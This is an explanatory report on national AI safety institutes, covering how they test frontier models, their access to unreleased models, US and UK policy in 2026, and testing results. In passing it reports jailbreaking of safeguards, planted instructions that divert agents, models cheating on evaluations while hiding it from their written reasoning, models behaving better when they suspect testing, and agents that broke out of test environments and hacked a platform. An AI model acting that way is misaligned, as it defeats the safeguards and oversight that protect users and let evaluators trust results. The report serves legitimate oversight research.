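# What the record of national AI safety institutes shows about international oversight of AI

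## What are AI safety institutes, and why would their record matter internationally?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed. The institutes are small technical teams without regulatory powers. They work mostly on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and some get to examine a model before its developer releases it.

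The institutes' record matters outside their own countries because governments are now discussing an international body with overlapping tasks. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries called for work on one, and the next day the US president rejected anything of the kind. No such body exists, so the national institutes offer the closest evidence of how one might perform. They deal with the same developers, models and scientific problems, but each works for a single government.

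### How the first institutes began

The British AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the institute around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that observers usually credit Britain with the idea of such institutes. The governments at Bletchley, including China's, signed a declaration that warned of deliberate misuse and of failures to keep models in line with what people intend, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The first institutes focused their testing on much the same risks.

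The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. The British institute was much larger from the start. Araujo and colleagues put its funding at around £100 million, with dozens of researchers, and the American institute's at $10 million, with about a dozen staff. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and Canada budgeted C$50 million for its institute.

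| Country | Founded | Parent body | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government decision, no statute |
| United States | November 2023 | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Executive decision, no statute |
| Japan | February 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (Cabinet Office) | Government decision |
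| Singapore | May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Designation of the existing Digital Trust Centre |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision with budget funding |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT, through a state research institute | Government decision; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, now provides for it |

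Governments created all six institutes by announcing them and giving them a budget, without an act of parliament or congress, and could in principle have closed them the same way. Among comparable bodies, only the EU AI Office, which opened in 2024 and does some similar testing, enforces a law. The British and American institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical bodies inside government, with a mandate that covered little besides the safety of advanced AI systems and no power to regulate. Besides testing systems, the institutes did research, helped write standards, and linked their governments to industry and to other governments.

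The idea has spread, at least among richer countries. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, several of which had British help. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists Kenya as the only African member of the institutes' international network, and proposes an African institute that would first have to secure the computing power to run tests. China had a "Chinese AI Safety Network" by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues saw little sign of government involvement in it.

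### What testing a model involves

A model evaluation is an experiment on an AI model. The tester picks a risk, such as the model helping someone break into computer networks, and turns it into tasks that can be scored. In a typical cyber task, the model gets control of a practice machine with a hidden flaw and has to reach a protected file. The tester runs the task many times and compares the model's success rate with that of earlier models or human specialists. In biology and chemistry, where the real task would be too dangerous to run, testers rely more on expert-graded questions and on trials that compare how volunteers perform with and without the model's help.

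Testers separately test a model's safeguards, which are the measures a developer adds to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. They act as attackers, rephrasing, disguising and splitting up forbidden requests until the model complies, and they record how much effort that took.

Success on one of these tests shows that a model can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions. The reliability of a reassuring result therefore depends on the testers' skill, so an institute needs staff who know how to get the most out of a model.

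An institute's tests can help a government estimate how long a dangerous capability will stay in the hands of a few companies. In one published comparison, the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, ran cyber tests on closed and open-weight models. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone can download an open-weight model and run it.) Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

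Pre-deployment testing means doing all this before release. Typically the developer gives the institute access to a near-final version of the model, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and the testers run what tests they can in the days or weeks available. They then tell the developer what they found. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can fix any problems, delay the release or go ahead anyway.

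The depth of access also matters. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can develop evaluations and probe for weaknesses through an ordinary software interface, but some research into a model's inner workings requires the weights. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

### Designs for an intergovernmental body

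Ho and colleagues, a group of academics and researchers including Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff, published their paper in July 2023, before any AI safety institute existed. It is still a good guide to the options. They describe four idealised bodies and openly discuss the weaknesses of each.

The most modest is a commission for scientific assessment, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Experts would write an agreed account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries, but the commission would make no rules. The IPCC, however, summarises a mature science, and its recent assessment drew on some 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison, which leaves governments more room to sway the conclusions. Broad membership makes such a commission more legitimate, but Ho and colleagues concede that it may also make it harder for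 the members to agree on anything meaningful. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI that is roughly this type of body.

A second proposal, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards and help countries apply them. Robert Trager co-wrote that paper and, with a different group, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which develops a version based on certification. Its proposed organisation would certify jurisdictions whose own oversight meets the international standard, and leave companies and individual models to national authorities. Certified countries would put pressure on uncertified ones by refusing imports that embody their AI, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. Ho and colleagues offer aviation as the precedent, since states close their airports to flights from jurisdictions without certification from the International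 Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

This literature often draws on aviation and shipping. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes lessons from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization, citing their technical standards, accident investigations and safety assessments. In both fields, national authorities do much of the hands-on work. In aviation, for example, ICAO writes the standards and audits the national regulators that certify aircraft. If AI followed the same pattern, national institutes or something like them would continue to test the models, and an international certificate would be about as reliable as the institute behind it.

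Inspection is a more intrusive job that the same organisation might take on. Ho and colleagues describe three levels of oversight. At the least intrusive level, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. At the next, outside reviewers examine a country's laws and sometimes their enforcement, as ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (the body that sets rules against money laundering) do. At the most intrusive, inspectors would locate and visit large data centres, a little like International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors at nuclear sites. Agreement gets harder with each step. States fear that rivals will cheat and that inspectors will take secrets, and Ho and colleagues cite the failed negotiations over verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. They were somewhat reassured that training a frontier model needs so much computing power that a large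 effort is hard to hide.

Joint research is the remaining option for oversight. An "AI Safety Project" would copy CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, by pooling researchers and computers and obtaining models through agreements with developers. Ho and colleagues raise two objections to it. It might pull safety researchers out of the companies where they are most needed, and the companies might refuse the access that would make the project worthwhile, for fear that someone copies their models. (The fourth body in the paper, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", would spread access to advanced AI among countries that lack it. That is mostly a development scheme, although membership could serve as a reward for accepting safety rules.)

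All the rule-making versions face two problems. The first is that many states take a long time to agree on standards, while AI changes quickly. The paper suggests that a small group of frontier states may have to act first on urgent risks, though this would make it harder to enlist everyone else later. The second is that somebody has to decide which models the rules cover, when a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later.

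In the paper, Ho and colleagues mentioned in passing that Britain's proposed Foundation Model Taskforce could become an international research effort, but it became a national institute instead.

### The official calls of 2026

For three years these designs circulated mainly among researchers, until incidents helped them reach a wider audience. In July 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the UN General Assembly debate that September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

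UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, as a co-chair recalled in a United Nations transcript of a dialogue that July. The most specific request came on 21 September in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It asks companies for mandatory pre-deployment testing, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. "Explore" is a weak commitment, but the proposed functions go well beyond scientific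 assessment. Of the six countries in the table above, only Canada and Singapore were among the first signatories.

Britain made a separate proposal. Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, presented it on 22 September in his first speech to the General Assembly as British prime minister. He promised to work for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI, as quoted in Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, and said the plan would bring in initiatives such as that of Norway, a leading backer of the joint statement. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that Britain intends to pursue the plan through its G20 presidency in 2027. In a briefing on the eve of the speech, Burnham named the UK institute's expertise among the reasons why Britain could be an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global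 AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

Hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting international dialogue drift toward global governance. American policy does not rule out every kind of agreement, since the Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. But most of the developers that any international body would want to examine are American, so American policy matters for every design above.

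### Two readings of the same record

On one reading, the institutes are a working prototype for international oversight. Before 2023, it was unclear whether a government could hire people able to test frontier models, or whether companies would let them in. The UK institute now reports more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge it "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, and note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its open-source testing software. British officials have also been testing unreleased models from American companies, though no treaty requires it. On this reading, a body backed by many states should get further than one medium-sized country has on voluntary terms, and the lack of legal powers is a normal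 shortcoming of a first version, which legislation could fix.

The opposite reading of the same voluntary terms is that this kind of oversight lasts only as long as developers and their host states allow it. The UK institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In late September 2026, within days of Burnham's speech, news broke that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister. Dependence on American models can also affect other policy. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, told reporters that the institute's special access to them was partly why the government would want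 to stay aligned with Washington, although he thought Britain could still sign the joint statement. An international body would need models from the same few companies, and its members would have more reasons to disagree.

These readings largely agree on the facts. Those who see the institutes as a prototype can accept that the access was fragile, and sceptics can accept that the testing was good. They disagree about what would happen if an international body did the work. With more states behind the tester, a developer or its government might find it harder to refuse. The host state might equally find more to object to, since more countries would see the findings. A British law would help with companies that want to sell in Britain, but it could not override an instruction from the White House.

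Praise for the institutes' technical work will not settle this, and neither will one interruption of 17 days. Five tests get closer to the disagreement:

- Access: do developers let an institute examine models before release, with the time and depth it needs, including when the company or its home government would prefer otherwise? Inspection and joint research both depend on this.
- Competence: does the testing turn up problems that the developer had missed, and does anything change as a result? Under a system that certifies jurisdictions, weak national testing would make the certificates hollow.
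- Sharing: can institutes pass findings to one another, sensitive ones included, and get comparable results when they run the same test on the same model?
- Durability: do an institute's budget, staff and mission survive a change of government or of political fashion? A body with many member states would live through dozens of elections.
- Independence: can an institute reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion when its access comes from the developer and its money from a ministry? Araujo and colleagues recorded this worry in 2024, when critics were already asking whether the close relations with industry that made the testing possible would cost the institutes their impartiality.

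## Do AI developers let government testers in before release?

Developers have usually let government testers in before release, at least since late 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all given government testers access to unreleased models, but they have kept the weights to themselves and have also skipped tests without breaking any law. Since June 2026, the US government has also had a growing say in who gets access to a new American model, and when.

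### The Bletchley promises

British access began in May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to let British officials test models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. The two sides had negotiated that phrase without settling what it meant in practice. It could have meant a copy of the model on secure government computers, or just a link to one running on the company's computers.

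The public commitment at the Bletchley summit that November was also looser than it sounded. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak described a historic agreement to test models before and after release. But in the text they endorsed, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and companies only recognised "the importance" of collaborating on tests, and no company pledged to hand over a model. The text also gives governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries", with a more general reservation for countries where companies deploy them, which gave Britain a weak basis for a claim on models built in California.

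In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the UK institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cited the story in its newsletter as a sign that the commitments had failed. Politico's report may have been incomplete, since nobody published a list of the models shared, and it was soon out of date. By January 2025, TIME had named three frontier models that the institute tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

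Google, the company with the best early record, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and gave it to the UK institute only afterwards. According to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, the public learned this in August, when a Google DeepMind spokesperson answered questions about an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians. They accused the company of breaking its international pledges. A breach of the Bletchley text in particular was hard to show because it had required so little of anyone.

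### Written agreements in America

In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the agreements the first of their kind and said the US institute would work closely with the British one when giving the companies feedback.

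Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then the institute had a new name and the country had a new president. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match the new commerce secretary's priorities. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a commentary published that month, noted that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or what it would do if a model tested badly.

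By mid-2026, five large American developers had promised the US government access to new models. Britain's access to the same models still depended mainly on goodwill and the quality of its testers.

### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

"Access" can mean several things, and the differences determine how much a test result is worth.

The most basic form of access is a chat interface, where testers send requests and read the answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. The UK institute's early tests worked this way. Some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could train its model to hide unsafe behaviour, so the developers agreed to keep no logs. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of their questions and used harmless stand-ins. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to design advanced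 experiments on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. A dangerous answer shows that the model has the ability, but after a refusal testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or is only declining to use it.

Testing a version with the safeguards removed resolves much of that ambiguity. Testers can measure what the model can do, then run the same tasks on the protected version to see how much the safeguards prevent. The model's unprotected abilities matter because someone may later get around the safeguards or steal the model. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. It also reports that its agreements allow testing in classified settings, where testers have less need for harmless stand-ins.

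Testers may also get to read the model's written reasoning, the notes that many models produce before they answer. These can show whether a model couldn't do a task or held back, and whether it suspected it was being tested. In an August 2026 study of cheating, British testers had these notes for at least some of the models. But the models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, a report by the technology news site TNW. Testers can therefore treat incriminating notes as good evidence of misbehaviour, but they can't conclude much from notes that show no sign of it.

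Internal documents show how well the company itself manages risk. An outsider who reads incident logs and unpublished risk assessments can check whether the company monitors its own use of a model and what its staff do when something goes wrong. Testing the model would not reveal this. NIST's announcements of the American agreements mention sharing information in general terms, but neither refers to company records. The best examples of outside access to company records come from private evaluators.

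Access to a model's weights would allow the deepest examination. British officials asked for them in 2023, and the developers refused outright. Sharing weights risks theft, and a company that gave its most valuable property to one government would find it hard to refuse others. The officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake, since the tests they had in mind would work through a chat interface. In early 2025 the UK institute still lacked the equipment and expertise to study weights properly. Irving told TIME that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed them. No developer is publicly known to have given an institute the weights of a closed frontier model.

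Time limits what testers can do. The Bletchley text and NIST's two announcements set no minimum number of days for testing. A short deadline does little to undermine a finding of danger, but it makes a reassuring result even weaker evidence of safety. Irving said that even the institute's full tests could not "confidently rule out all risks", and thought that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies.

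### Washington's 30-day review

In spring 2026 the US government began to take a much closer interest in new models. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House then opposed the company's plan to share it with another 70 organisations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them.

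The president's executive order of 2 June was milder. Donald Trump had called off a signing event in May because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. An analyst quoted in a memo by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), thought the order was otherwise much the same as the earlier drafts.

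The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the procedure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The period ends when the first of these partners get the model, though news reports usually described it as the 30 days before public release, which could come much later.

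The order gives NIST, the US institute's parent, only a consulting role, and the threshold covers only cyber capabilities. It also expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled its analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications".

Those implications appeared within two weeks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just released, and the company took both offline to comply. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would, at the administration's request, limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved (AP, 2026). OpenAI objected to such a process becoming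 the "long-term default".

The critics had different complaints. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, protested that appointees were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Although the White House still called participation voluntary, by July the government was approving the lists of companies allowed to use both developers' restricted models, according to CNBC's sources, cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

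### Is it still voluntary?

Calling the American review "voluntary" is now misleading. No law requires developers to submit models, and the order disclaims any power to require it. But every developer has now seen the Commerce Department take a rival's new products off the market with a single directive. Whatever the order says about licensing, a company deciding whether to cooperate has to weigh the risk of the same happening to its own products.

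However, Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements in 2024, when nobody was making such threats. There is also no sign that the June directive was a punishment for Anthropic refusing a test. It restricted who could use the models, and the government could have imposed it on a company that had cooperated fully.

In the voluntary pact of 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding", the heads of the largest American AI companies promised internal controls on their models and outside auditors to check them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it. The companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Trump also promised an oversight board but did not say who would sit on it.

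Sharing information about incidents was becoming less voluntary. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Subpoenas are legally binding, and the FTC used these to demand company records, a kind of access that the testing agreements do not mention. But it was investigating possible violations after the fact, which is no substitute for testing before release.

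### Private evaluators go further inside

Meanwhile, some private organisations were getting deeper access than any institute is known to have had. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

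The case for placing testers inside a company is that a test just before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Developers use new models internally long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's own controls. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If Apollo Research, which itself evaluates AI models, is right, an international body that copied the institutes' usual form of access would also miss serious risks.

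On 15 October Anthropic announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It presented this as part of a commitment it had made in September, and also cited the White House pact. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access too. OpenAI's first agreements, which it described on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covered METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ considerably:

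| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, before the October terms | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff on site, with company equipment and internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays; Apollo Research can describe the limits of its work |
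| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, came to the same conclusion, although he praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

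The first test of Anthropic's arrangement had mixed results. Under the old terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had redacted nothing, although it had the right to block the whole review. On 5 November METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster.

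That probably follows from the better access, though it looks like a step backwards. The earlier review drew on a single document, while the later one drew on a large amount of confidential data. METR could also disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. Its main conclusions were published, and some were uncomfortable for Anthropic. According to AP's (2026) summary, METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

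Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. Members of an international body would be in the same position, and a government that distrusts the developer's home state may not accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. The private arrangements do show that some developers will open their files to outsiders. But developers currently choose the evaluator themselves, and it is less clear that they would give the same access to officials who answer to dozens of governments.

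### Does access fail when it matters most?

Critics of voluntary testing argue that companies will cooperate while it is easy and stop when the stakes rise. The best evidence for this is Mythos 5.1. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times story that Anthropic released the model to selected partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute, although comparable American organisations did get access. The model had strong hacking abilities and, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaxed safeguards, which made it the kind of system the institute exists to examine. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Financial Times called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was an earlier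 case.

Yet the companies did submit some dangerous models for testing. Anthropic had let the same institute test Mythos Preview in April, when that model was causing alarm in Washington. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, at about the time the Mythos 5.1 story broke. If developers simply hid their most dangerous models, we would expect them to have withheld Mythos Preview first.

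Politics fits the cases of 2026 better. British officials suspected that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration, and later that month the White House asked for new models to be held back from Britain. But danger and politics are connected, because the models' hacking abilities led Washington to treat them as security assets. More capable models will probably give a host government stronger reasons to keep foreign testers out, even when the developer is willing to let them in.

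This evidence comes from a handful of cases. The public learns of refusals through leaks and press enquiries, and the institutes publish no full list of the models they have tested or asked to test. The American institute, for example, has not named the models in its 40 evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often voluntary access fails, though it has clearly failed more than once.

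Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that it produced tests while legislators were still debating. Sunak had the developers' promises of access a month after the British taskforce began, and within two years the UK institute had examined unreleased models from three leading developers. Agreements are also easier to update than statutes, which helps because the relevant tests change every few months. These are good reasons to have started with voluntary access but weaker reasons to stop there, because the American agreements changed when a new commerce secretary wanted different things from them, and a company can change its mind just as easily.

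### Making tests compulsory

Britain has been promising a law for more than two years. Before the 2024 election, which it won by a landslide, the Labour Party pledged "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2025 TIME found that no such rules had reached Parliament, and in November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that a power to compel developers would still require legislation. The delay also affects the institute itself. Irving told TIME that it is hard to avoid keeping on good terms with companies "in a purely voluntary regime", which is awkward for a body that may have to criticise them.

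A British law that made testing a condition of sale would have little effect on a model like Mythos 5.1, which only selected partners can use, unless it also covered limited releases.

The more important proposal is American. Dario Amodei, who heads the company that withheld Mythos 5.1, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) for a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

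Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. In May, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* had raised a similar objection to compulsory tests, along with the worry that they would slow American developers while foreign rivals carried on. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. But Amodei's rules are aimed at frontier developers, and a high enough threshold would exempt most of the firms that Sacks's objection is meant to protect.

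For other countries, the main question is which testers such a law would let in. An American statute could require developers to admit American testers but still leave testers from Britain or an international body needing the US government's permission. These outside testers would have a secure right to test only if Congress granted it or the United States promised it by treaty.

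## What has government testing found, and what did it change?

Access is useful only if testers find something and somebody acts on it. The institutes have measured a steep rise in what models can do, and British testers have broken the safeguards of every system they tried. There is less evidence that the testing changed anything. Developers have confirmed some fixes, and testers elsewhere have adopted British software, but there is no well-documented case of a developer delaying a release because of an institute's findings. In July 2026, one of the UK institute's own tests went badly wrong when AI agents began to target real people online.

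### What the UK institute found

The broadest set of results is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK institute (AISI) published in December 2025. It covers two years of tests, mainly on large language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

The testers measured hacking ability with tasks graded by the experience a person would need to complete them. Models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and an average of 50% by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which normally require ten years' experience.

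Safeguards improved too. The testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. Between two models released six months apart, the effort needed to find one rose 40-fold, though the testers still succeeded. Good safeguards can evidently slow an attacker down a great deal, but a government can't count on them to stop a patient expert.

These figures are a year old, and progress has since sped up. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend.

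One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, whose results AISI published on 13 April 2026. The institute gave it the usual "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model searches for a protected file, and also tested it on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together as a real intruder would. Mythos Preview continued the upward trend on the challenges and did much better than earlier models on the ranges. In three of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no model had done before. Within about three weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a range. These results don't show that either model could take over a well-guarded company, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

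Leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, so such results also give a rough forecast of what anyone will soon be able to download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

Besides hacking and weapons, the institute has studied how conversational AI persuades people, in work published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in the experiments, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The techniques that made models more persuasive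 also tended to make them less accurate.

The participants had agreed to hold a political conversation with a chatbot, so the effect may be smaller on voters who are free to end the chat. The result is still a problem for any oversight scheme that examines only the largest models before release, because much of the persuasive power came from training that someone other than the developer could add afterward.

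### What the US institute found

The US institute's best-known solo reports are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models). The gap was widest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model.

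The gap was wider on security. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted to divert them from the user's task.

These findings could help a company choose between models. They are weaker evidence of whether government testing restrains developers, because the models were already public and DeepSeek had no chance to fix problems before release. But the US institute could download the weights, so it didn't need anyone's permission to test the models. An international body could do the same from its first day, regardless of what the US and Chinese governments thought of it.

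### One test from task to conclusion

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the test from task to conclusion.

The institutes used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 security flaws that researchers found after 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Turning a flaw into an attack takes several increasingly difficult steps, and the benchmark measures how far a model gets.

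The leading American models averaged about 76%. Kimi K3 scored far lower and failed at the hardest levels, but it beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model on the test. Kimi K3 also helped with the attacks, and its safeguards did not prevent this. The institutes concluded that it was well behind the leading American models in offensive cyber skills.

The test supports little beyond that conclusion. The flaws all came from one unusually complex piece of software, and researchers had already found them, so the score is weak evidence of whether Kimi K3 can discover new flaws in, for example, a hospital's network. Some published material about the flaws may also have been in the models' training data.

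Scores also depend on computing power. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the UK institute cautioned that same month that a result means little without knowing how much computing power the model was given. A model that fails after an hour's work may succeed after a day's. Scores can also be too high, because the institute has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and undetected cheating inflates the results.

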